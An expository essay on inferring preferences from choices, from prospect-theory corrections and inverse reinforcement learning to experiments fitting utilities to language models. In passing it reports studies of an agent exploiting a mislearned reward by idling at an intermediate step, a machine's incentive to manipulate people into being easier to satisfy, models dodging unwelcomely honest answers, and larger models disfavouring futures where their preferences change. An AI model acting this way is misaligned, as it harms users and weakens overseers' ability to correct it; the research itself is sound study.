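Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a correction for decisions a professional must make for someone else, such as a doctor treating an unconscious patient. They use prospect theory to estimate how the patient overweighted some probabilities and underweighted others in earlier answers. They then replace these weights with the true probabilities and calculate what the patient would prefer. Infante and colleagues ask what error this removes. People who give the Allais answers behave as if they had false beliefs about the odds, but they have just read the probabilities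 and could repeat them correctly.

Leonard Savage gave the Allais answers himself, then changed one of them. He imagined deciding each gamble by drawing one of 100 numbered tickets, and saw that within each choice 89 of the tickets would pay the same whichever option he took. Both choices therefore depended on whether he would exchange $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He wouldn't, so he decided that his second choice had been wrong. Infante and colleagues accept that this was a reasonable way to settle the conflict, but see no reason to think it was the only correct one.

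Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker admit that the existence of true preferences is controversial, but say their assumptions are the best available when someone, such as a doctor, has to decide before the controversy is settled. Infante and colleagues don't object to purification if it is only a way of tidying data, which they call "regularisation". Similarly, an economist whose model allows each worker only one home may have to pick one address for a man with two, but she shouldn't claim to have discovered which is his true home.

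Purification is easier to defend without the assumption that the true ranking is complete. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed discarding choices that people made when they couldn't process the relevant information properly, and keeping only the rankings on which the remaining choices agree. Suppose one person values a mug at $3.12 as a chooser and $7.12 as a seller. In both roles she prefers the mug to $3 and $8 to the mug, but she has no true preference between the mug and $5, because that choice depends on her role. This version can still count choosing the wrong energy tariff as a mistake, and it doesn't assume an inner agent with a preference between every two options. However, policymakers often can't use it to determine which option is better, and someone still has to decide which choices to discard.

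Even a complete ranking of a person's purified preferences might not show what is good for her. Fanciullo points out in *On Sense and Preference* that her perfectly rational self could have very different interests from hers, so getting what that self would want might leave her indifferent.

### One behaviour, opposite rewards

AI researchers face a similar problem when they want a machine to learn what people value. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares it with the methods economists use to estimate preferences from a series of choices. Both assume that the agent is trying to maximise its expected reward over time. In one application, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off factors such as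 traffic, distance and scenery, and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16–24%.

An agent's behaviour doesn't determine a unique reward function, though good recommendations don't require one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons for this ambiguity. A constant reward fits all behaviour, just as a constant utility fits any purchases. Doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. The behaviour we have seen may also be the best way to pursue either of two quite different goals. If the agent always chooses well, watching it in more environments can help with this last problem.

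People don't always choose well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore describe a person by two things, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and it includes all her biases and blunders as well as her skill. If π is what she would do in every situation, then

p(R) = π.

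We observe at most π, and have to work out both p and R from it.

Suppose Ana's rewards are 1 for coffee, 0.7 for tea and 0 for hot water, and her planner always picks the option with the highest reward. She takes coffee when there is some and tea when there isn't. Now suppose the rewards are reversed, so that coffee is worth −1, tea −0.7 and hot water still 0, and her planner always picks the option with the lowest reward. She makes the same choices, so they fit both a perfectly rational Ana who loves coffee and a perfectly perverse Ana who hates it.

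The trick works for any planner. Define −p as the planner that does with each reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Offering Ana a new drink would not help us choose between the descriptions, because they predict the same behavior in every situation, including what she would say. If she tells us that she loves coffee, then under the perverse description this is one more act that goes against her goals.

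Ana's behaviour also fits stranger descriptions. She could value nothing and have a planner that produces the same actions whatever the rewards are. Or she could get a reward of 1 for doing whatever she does at each moment, like Alex with the twitching. Any reward function fits her behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann add that if all reward functions remain possible, then whatever a machine does to help her, there is some reward function for which it would lose at least half as much reward as the worst possible mistake would.

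### Why a simpler explanation doesn't help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the evidence by preferring the simpler one, but this doesn't rule out an Ana who hates coffee and always fails to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding two short instructions that reverse p and R turns a program for p and R into one for −p and −R, and adding the same instructions again turns it back. The sensible and perverse descriptions must therefore be about equally simple.

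Descriptions on which Ana values nothing do even better on simplicity. If we have a program for a planner and reward function that fit her behaviour, we can turn it into a program for her behaviour by applying the planner to the rewards. So no description can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The description "do what Ana does, and value everything at 0" is only slightly more complex than the behaviour, so it is nearly as simple as any description could be.

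A sensible description of a person's values has to contain more than we need to predict her choices. Suppose again that she values a mug at $3.12 as a chooser and $7.12 as a seller. Those two numbers are enough to predict her, but to separate her values from her mistakes, we also have to say what the mug is really worth to her. If we say $5, she overvalues it by $2.12 as a seller and undervalues it by $1.88 as a chooser. We would need to make similar judgements about all her other biases, and people from different cultures, or even one person on different days, may make them differently.

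Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the sensible and perverse descriptions are about equally simple. They only conjecture that sensible descriptions are more complicated than empty ones, and they support this with examples like these. Both claims assume a reasonable programming language, since we could invent one in which any description we chose was a single character. Counting the time a program takes to run doesn't make simplicity favour the sensible description either, because the empty description takes hardly any longer than working out what Ana does.

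### Assumptions that do help

We have to add an assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative", because they concern what counts as choosing well and we can't deduce them from behaviour alone. One example is Lewis's rule that Karl's desires should give him good reasons for what he does. This rule excludes the perverse planner.

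Many researchers assume that people are roughly rational but make random errors. If Ana is choosing between coffee and tea, the usual formula is

probability of coffee = exp(u(coffee)/σ) / [exp(u(coffee)/σ) + exp(u(tea)/σ)],

where σ is a positive number that measures how random her choices are. If coffee is worth 1 more than tea and σ is 1, she takes coffee 73% of the time. Better options are always more likely, so she can't be perverse. But we would see the same 73% if coffee were worth 2 more and σ were 2, so her choices give only the ratio.

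The formula doesn't imply that Ana makes errors. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive it by assuming that people always choose what is best for them, but for reasons partly hidden from the researcher. Ana might take tea on 27% of mornings because she has a sore throat or slept well. We therefore can't tell from the percentages alone whether she is making mistakes or has reasons we can't see.

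Random error is also a poor model of the mug valuations. If we averaged 90 valuations from sellers at $7.12 and 10 from choosers at $3.12, we would conclude that a mug was worth $6.72. With 10 sellers and 90 choosers, we would get $3.52. Collecting more data in the same proportions would make us more confident in each estimate without bringing the two closer together. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) makes this objection to using one fixed level of rationality when training AI systems on human judgements. It reports better results from adjusting the level where a judgement seems biased, even when bias is detected imperfectly. It also warns that letting a language model overrule what people say risks paternalism.

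Another option is to assume that mistakes fade with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still learning to get what she wants. It proves that the observer can learn her rewards with a guaranteed degree of success under some assumptions about how she improves, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases. The approach suits a newcomer learning to use an office coffee machine better than it suits people who overprice their mugs, unless they would stop overpricing them after selling enough.

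We could also look at how someone decides. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player whose hand can be beaten only by one unlikely pair of cards. Her opponent, Bob, bets confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his manner that he will probably win. If she were a program, we could check whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above a half or below it. This is a point in favour of mentalism, since what happens inside her distinguishes two goals that led to the same act. But we would have to know which number in the program represents her chance of winning, and human brains have no labels identifying what represents such an estimate.

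Showing Ana Bob's cards might be easier. If he turned out to have the winning pair, a player who wanted money would fold and one who wanted to flatter him would call. Even this test works only if we assume that she acts sensibly on what she sees. We routinely make that assumption about each other, and it usually works well. People may still be able to know what Ana wants, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that they must be relying on more than her behaviour and a preference for simple theories.

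The assumption also matters when somebody changes a person's behaviour. If a manipulative advert makes Ana buy a gadget, we could say that she values gadgets after seeing adverts and that buying it was perfectly rational, or that the advert made her act against her values. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine unsure which description is right might have an incentive to turn her into someone easier to satisfy.

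### Ends and means

Let us now suppose that people choose well. Their choices may still not show what they value for its own sake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may love vegetables, or she may hate them and eat them for her health. If she loves them, the assistant should cook them more often. If she is thinking of her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. (Fanciullo would say that the Alice who hates vegetables prefers them only in a "behavioural" sense, like someone who goes to the dentist despite loathing every minute.)

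The assistant could find out by offering her a healthy ice cream. Changing the circumstances often separates ends from means in this way, because it breaks the link between them. For example, the man who drove to the shop for chocolate would get 10 from a successful trip, and so would a man who valued being at the shop at 6 and having chocolate at 4. But if both knew that the shop had run out of chocolate, and driving still had a value of −1, the trip would be worth −1 to the first man and 5 to the second, so only the second would go.

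This works only if we know what they believe, and beliefs cause particular trouble when researchers ask people to compare short clips of behaviour, a common way of training AI systems. A chess player whose only goal is to win will prefer a clip in which her side captures the queen, because she expects it to lead to a win. If researchers assume that she judges only what happens in the clip, they will conclude that she values capturing queens. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose scoring each clip by the rewards in it plus the future rewards the person expects afterwards. They prove that if people judge clips this way, a reward function that fits their choices under this model will also rank whole futures as they do, even if their expectations are wrong.

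Mistaking a means for an end can be a serious error. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that must wait a long time with no reward, then pass through a step with a reward of −1 to reach a large reward, after which it starts waiting again. If the large reward is 100 and the wait averages 98 steps, a full cycle averages 100 steps and earns 99, or about 1 per step. Now suppose the agent learned from human choices that the middle step is itself worth 5, because people were pleased to see it get there. It can collect 5 at every step by staying there forever, whereas completing the cycle earns only 105 every 100 steps. By the standard of what people wanted, staying there loses 1 at every step, the worst possible result.

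### Two sets of values or two notations

The middle step did harm because the agent could collect the extra reward without ever giving it back. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to reward the steps towards a goal without changing which behaviour is best. Suppose the man gets 6 when he reaches the shop and 4 when he gets chocolate there, but loses 6 if he leaves without any. Leaving out the cost of driving, we can compare this with the other two reward functions:

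| What happens | Chocolate 10 | Shop 6, chocolate 4 | Shop 6, chocolate 4, lose 6 on leaving without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| He goes and gets chocolate | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| He goes and the shop has none | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| He stays at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An empty shop lets us identify the man who likes shops, but the first and last columns are the same. Changing the chance that the shop has chocolate, or the number of shops, wouldn't separate them either.

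Ng, Harada and Russell's general method gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. On moving from s to s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the factor by which rewards shrink with each step into the future. In the table γ is 1, the potential is 6 in the shop and 0 everywhere else, and chocolate is worth 10. Arriving at the shop therefore adds 6 and leaving takes it away again, so getting chocolate and going home brings 10 − 6 = 4.

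The extra rewards cancel because each step takes away the potential that the step before it added. Even staying in the shop for ever gains nothing if γ is below 1. With γ at 0.9, arriving adds 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and each later step in the shop subtracts 0.6, which adds up to exactly 5.4 when discounted back to the start. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other way of adding rewards to steps can change which behaviour is best in some environment. Their method is now called potential-based reward shaping, and engineers use it because a learner rewarded only at the end may take a very long time to find that reward.

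Marklund and Van Roy's way of scoring clips doesn't distinguish the two functions either. If a clip starts at home and ends as the man enters a shop that is sure to have chocolate, one function gives 0 for the clip itself and 10 for what follows, while the other gives 6 and 4, so the total is 10 under both. This doesn't contradict their theorem, because both functions rank complete trips the same way.

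*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) defines goals as preferences between probability distributions over finite histories. If we count only complete trips as histories, the two functions represent the same goal. They differ if a history can end partway through a trip. If the man died in the shop before buying anything, his trip would score 6 under the shaped function and 0 under the plain one. We could remove this difference by subtracting 6 from the shaped score whenever a history ends in the shop, and both functions would then lead to the same choices between histories.

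A revealed preference theorist and an interpretationist should then both say that there is one set of preferences, though the interpretationist might write it in the plain notation because "he wants chocolate" is easier to use. The test for purely instrumental value supports them. If the man learns that the shop is empty, he has no reason to go there, although the shaped function still assigns 6 to arriving. So the 6 and the 4 aren't the values he places on the shop and the chocolate. If someone brought chocolate to his house, the shaped function would have to assign the full 10 to that.

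A mentalist can describe a case in which the numbers stand for different things. Suppose a second man loves being in shops but is so ashamed to leave one empty-handed that the shame exactly cancels the pleasure. On every complete trip he does what the man who wants only chocolate would do, yet he has feelings about shops that the other man lacks. We could tell them apart by offering both a pill that prevents this shame and so separates it from the pleasure. The man who loves shops might take it and spend the afternoon in an empty one, while the other man would have no use for it. If nothing could separate the two feelings, the men would always leave the shop at the same time, and a mentalist would have to point to what they felt while inside.

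## Whether consistent choices show that language models have values

The two men who drive to the shop are hard to tell apart partly because we can't rerun their lives. Researchers can do something close to this with a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to act as a helpful assistant. They can give it the same choice thousands of times without it remembering its earlier answers, change one word of the question, or tell it to play a different character. If the developer has published the model's internal numbers, researchers can also alter its calculations while it is making a choice.

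### Fitting a utility scale to paired choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time, asked which state the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. Answers can vary between attempts and depend on which option comes first, so the researchers asked each question 20 times, ten in each order.

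They then gave every outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with an average μ and a variance σ². According to this model,

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the parrot has an average of 1, a kayak has an average of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the parrot 84% of the time. If both variances were 2, it would choose the parrot only 69% of the time. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until these percentages match the observed ones as closely as possible.

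We can check the fit by using the numbers to predict choices that were left out of the fitting. The predictions were correct for 92.0% of these choices for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. The fit was better for more capable models, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

These utilities are calculated from how reliably a model chooses one outcome over another, not from what it would risk to get it. If a model always chose $11 over $10, the formula would give the two amounts very different utilities, even if the extra dollar hardly mattered. Mazeika and colleagues therefore included gambles among the options and compared each gamble's fitted utility with the average utility of its prizes. The two were closer in more capable models, which suggests that the utilities measure more than reliability.

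They also tested for instrumental values with 20 small scenarios. In one, the first starting point leads to a good ending with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.2. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, the starting points should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' utilities fit this pattern more closely, and the effect disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities.

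Some of the fitted values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly. The exact rate depends on assuming that the utility of N lives follows the curve U = a ln N + b, on which going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". But the models only produced a letter for each answer, and none of the outcomes they chose between depended on it. The experiment therefore shows a stable ranking of outcomes in their answers. We need other evidence to tell whether the models would act to bring about the outcomes they rank highest.

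### Making models do the work they choose

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks the models chose. In one experiment, the models picked which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the website Quora. In another, the models picked between realistic jobs from different industries and began work, and the researchers cut them off without warning after 300 tokens (roughly, word fragments).

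On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles. The correlation between capability and the probability of a cycle was −0.67, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. But some models strongly favoured either the first or the second option regardless of what it was, and this alone can produce cycles. Suppose a model always takes the first option, and we offer it X or Y, then Y or Z, then Z or X. It chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X without comparing the tasks.

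When Wang and colleagues removed the six most biased models, the correlation weakened to −0.60. A correlation based only on the models' rank order weakened to −0.43, which could easily be chance with 14 models. For the jobs, the correlation among the 13 less biased models was only −0.25, which could also easily be chance.

Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That makes sense if we are worried about a trader who can choose the order of the offers. But the results without the biased models are more useful for judging whether more capable models have more consistent preferences among tasks, and they support that claim less strongly.

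In a third experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 20 words or 40. Half the tasks were tedious (sorting words, converting temperatures, writing Roman numerals) and half were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). For the same amount of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. The difference was larger in more capable models, though the evidence for this trend was weaker among models that answered without first reasoning step by step.

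Wang and colleagues argue that developers are unlikely to have trained this aversion deliberately, since customers want help with tedious work. But the tedious tasks had answers that someone could check, while a metaphor has no single correct answer. Every extra temperature is another chance to make a mistake, so a model trained to be accurate might choose the short list. It might also be imitating people, who often complain in writing about dull work. Wang and colleagues didn't test models that had only learned to predict text, so they can't tell which stage of training produced the aversion.

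Training to please people offers a more direct explanation of another result, the models' tendency to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. On the fitted scale, a model offered such a question and an otherwise similar one would choose the second about 86% of the time. Many developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people may give low ratings to answers they don't want to hear.

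Training may explain where the tendency came from, but that doesn't show that the models lack a preference. People learn to avoid awkward conversations because others react badly, and they still prefer to avoid them. Training would explain the choices without a preference only if it had taught the models what to say when offered such a choice and affected nothing else they did.

### Investments and diagnoses

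Before producing each token, a language model gives every possible token a score called a logit and converts these scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that economists use the formula for this conversion to model choices with random error. The logits take the place of utilities, and a setting called temperature replaces σ. If A's logit is 2 higher than B's and the temperature is 1, the model picks A over B 88% of the time.

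Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments with different average returns and risks. All twelve were risk averse, some much more than others. Their choices were almost perfectly transitive, and they nearly always chose an investment that was better on both return and risk. But changing the order of the options, or adding a third that was clearly worse, could change how strongly a model favoured one investment over another.

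Suppose changing the order of the options reduces A's lead over B by 0.5. If the lead was 2, A's chance of being chosen falls from 88% to 82%, and A remains the favourite. If the lead was only 0.2, A's chance falls from 55% to 43%, and the model now seems to prefer B. This is why Buchanan and Foster find that a model's ranking is fairly stable while the strength of its preferences is not.

A logit alone doesn't show that a model has a preference. When a model completes the sentence "The capital of France is", "Paris" has a much higher logit than "Lyon", but this doesn't mean the model prefers Paris to be the capital. The investment choices are better evidence of a preference because they vary consistently with return and risk across many pairs.

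Choices under uncertainty also depend on beliefs, as in Ramsey's bets. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, therefore asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition. They separately asked the models to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They then worked out which utility function would best explain the decisions.

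Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness costs 4 and deferring costs 0.5. The expected costs are then:

| Probability of illness | Diagnose | Rule out | Defer | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Rule out |
| 30% | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 | Defer |
| 70% | 0.3 | 2.8 | 0.5 | Diagnose |

If a model consistently decides in this way, its choices reveal that it treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues tested three models, one of them at two levels of reasoning, and found a substantial but imperfect match between the models' decisions and the inferred costs. All the models struggled to describe the costs that explained their decisions and to adopt different costs specified by the researchers.

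The poor descriptions don't show that the models have no preferences, since people also misdescribe what drives their choices. The models' failure to adopt new costs is some evidence that their preferences aren't just whatever the prompt specifies. But the models may have tried to use the new costs and combined them badly with the probabilities, which would be a mistake about means.

### Offering models what they rank highly

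If Ana badly wanted a charity to get a grant, we would expect her to write a better application for it than for a charity she cared less about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do the same. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices among outcomes such as saving the lives of people from different countries or passing different policies. The utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

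The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won. They compared each model's texts for outcomes in the top third of its own ranking with its texts for outcomes in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better without knowing which outcome each was written for.

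Zhou and Ackerman also made several other changes to the prompt, to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice:

| Change to the prompt | How often the text with the change won, excluding ties |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An added instruction to try hard | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer instead of "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
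| A harmful outcome instead of no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since telling them to try hard improved their work. Larger gaps in utility didn't improve their writing, and they wrote no better to save 1,000 lives than in a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference.

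Alternatively, the models may have wanted the outcome but not believed that the sponsor would pay. They wrote worse texts when the prize was harmful, as if the consequences mattered, which is some evidence against this explanation. But training against helping with harmful projects might make a model write worse whenever one appears in the prompt, whether or not it expects the project to happen. A better test would use a prize that the model could observe itself receiving.

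The role-play result is hard to explain if the models' texts show what they care about. Telling a model that it is world-class gives it no new reason to do well, but this improved the writing, while offering a prize the model had ranked highly did not. This makes sense if the model writes as the character in the prompt would. That character will answer a question about which lives to save, but its answer doesn't require it to write a better essay later.

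Preferences do predict some other behaviour. As Zhou and Ackerman report, Katarina Slama and colleagues found in 2026 that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and which requests they refused. Preferences had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks. Advice and refusals resemble the original questions more than effort does, since they also require a model to say which option it favours.

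Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared 15 standard tests of preference with how models played three games. In such games, what is good for one player can be bad for the group. For example, players might decide how much money to keep and how much to put into a pot that benefits everyone. The researchers gave the models characters with different priorities, such as their own winnings, equality or the environment.

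Preferences inferred from the tests didn't consistently predict play in the games, but a description fitted to one game did help predict choices in the others. The description included preferences, limited planning, a tendency to repeat earlier moves and random error, so it could treat some bad moves as mistakes. The models may therefore have fairly general tendencies that questions about isolated choices don't measure. However, part of what carries over between games could be the way a model plays rather than its preferences.

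### A preference inside the model

None of these experiments shows what produces a model's choices. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for a state inside two models that represents how favourable an option is. They fitted utilities to the models' choices between tasks, then searched for a weighted sum of each model's internal activity that would predict those utilities. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the utilities of new tasks, and 0.83 for tasks on topics the researchers had left out when fitting the weighted sum.

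They then changed the activity directly, pushing it in the favourable direction as Gemma processed one task and in the opposite direction as it processed the other. Across the range of pushes they tried, the chance that Gemma chose the task given the favourable push rose from about 1% to about 99%. Equally large pushes in a random direction had no effect.

Changing the state changes the choice, so the state helps cause the choice as well as correlating with it. This addresses one of Beck's objections to revealed preferences, that a pattern of choices can't cause those choices. But the state may represent something broader than preference. The same weighted sum also distinguished true statements from false ones, so it might partly measure whether something would be a good answer.

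The score also depends on the character the model is playing. By default, Gemma's score averaged 4.52 higher for completing a harmless request than a harmful one. When the researchers told it to play an evil character, the order reversed, with harmful requests scoring 1.15 higher. A comparison program that processed the same conversations but didn't make Gemma's choices showed no such reversal. Telling a model that it adored cheese similarly raised the scores of tasks about cheese.

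So the characters seem to share part of the mechanism that ranks options, although they rank the options differently. The default weights predicted the evil character's utilities with a modest correlation of 0.24, which is better than the −0.15 we would get by assuming that the evil character had the default preferences.

Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign that the models have preferences of their own that stay the same whichever character they play, as an actor's do. The helpful assistant is also a character, and the model plays it unless a prompt asks for another.

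Role-play doesn't rule out preferences in the model, because something inside it still ranks the options and influences the choice. But it makes it harder to say whether those preferences belong to the model or to the characters it plays. If the preferences belong to the model, they switch from harmless tasks in one conversation to harmful ones in the next. Each character's ranking is more stable, but the same model can produce any number of characters.

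### Four accounts of the same model

A revealed preference theorist can say that a model prefers short lists of temperatures to long ones if it reliably chooses them, without deciding whether it finds the work boring. But she must say how far the pattern extends. The models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment reliably named certain people when asked whose lives to save, but then made no extra effort to save them. She should therefore say that the models have a preference about how to answer, and wait for other choices before saying that they prefer those people to live.

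A researcher has to decide which changes to a prompt create a new option and which leave it the same. Telling a model to play an evil character may create a different agent, or it may put the same agent in a different situation. Swapping the labels A and B should not affect which option the model prefers, so if the preference reverses with the labels, the model was choosing by letter or position.

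Gilg and colleagues found a state that varies with how a model ranks tasks and helps cause its choices, which is much of what a mentalist is looking for. But Dietrich and List treat a preference as a state that motivates an agent to act, and we would expect the same state to affect more than one kind of act. So far, there is better evidence that models have preferences about tasks than about outcomes in the world. A model may have something like a preference about what to do next without caring what happens after the conversation. We could test this by offering it an easier or more interesting task as a reward for good writing.

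An interpretationist would compare two explanations. The first is that the model wants certain outcomes and acts to achieve them. The second is that it says what its current character would probably say. The second explains why a change of character reverses the ranking, why "world-class" improves an essay and why a prize doesn't. It currently fits the evidence about outcomes in the world better than the first. For choices between tasks, the two explanations often predict the same choice, since a helpful character that dislikes sorting words will also pick the short list. If nothing else favours either explanation, Lewis's cautious approach would leave it indeterminate whether the model wants to avoid the work.

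If valuing requires more than wanting, the experiments show much less about whether models have values. None of them tests whether a model is disappointed when something it ranks highly is lost, or whether it treats its own attitudes as justified. In the closest experiment, Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which the model's ranking of two outcomes had reversed. The more strongly a larger model currently preferred one of the outcomes, the lower it tended to rank such a future. This looks a little like valuing on Lewis's definition, because the models seem to favour keeping their current preferences.

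But the models expressed this attitude by answering "A" or "B", just as they expressed their attitude to parrots. We would expect a person who valued honesty to resist at least some attempts to make her stop caring about it, whereas one sentence in a prompt can reverse which tasks a model favours. Mazeika and colleagues say that their results don't show present-day models actively resisting changes to their values.
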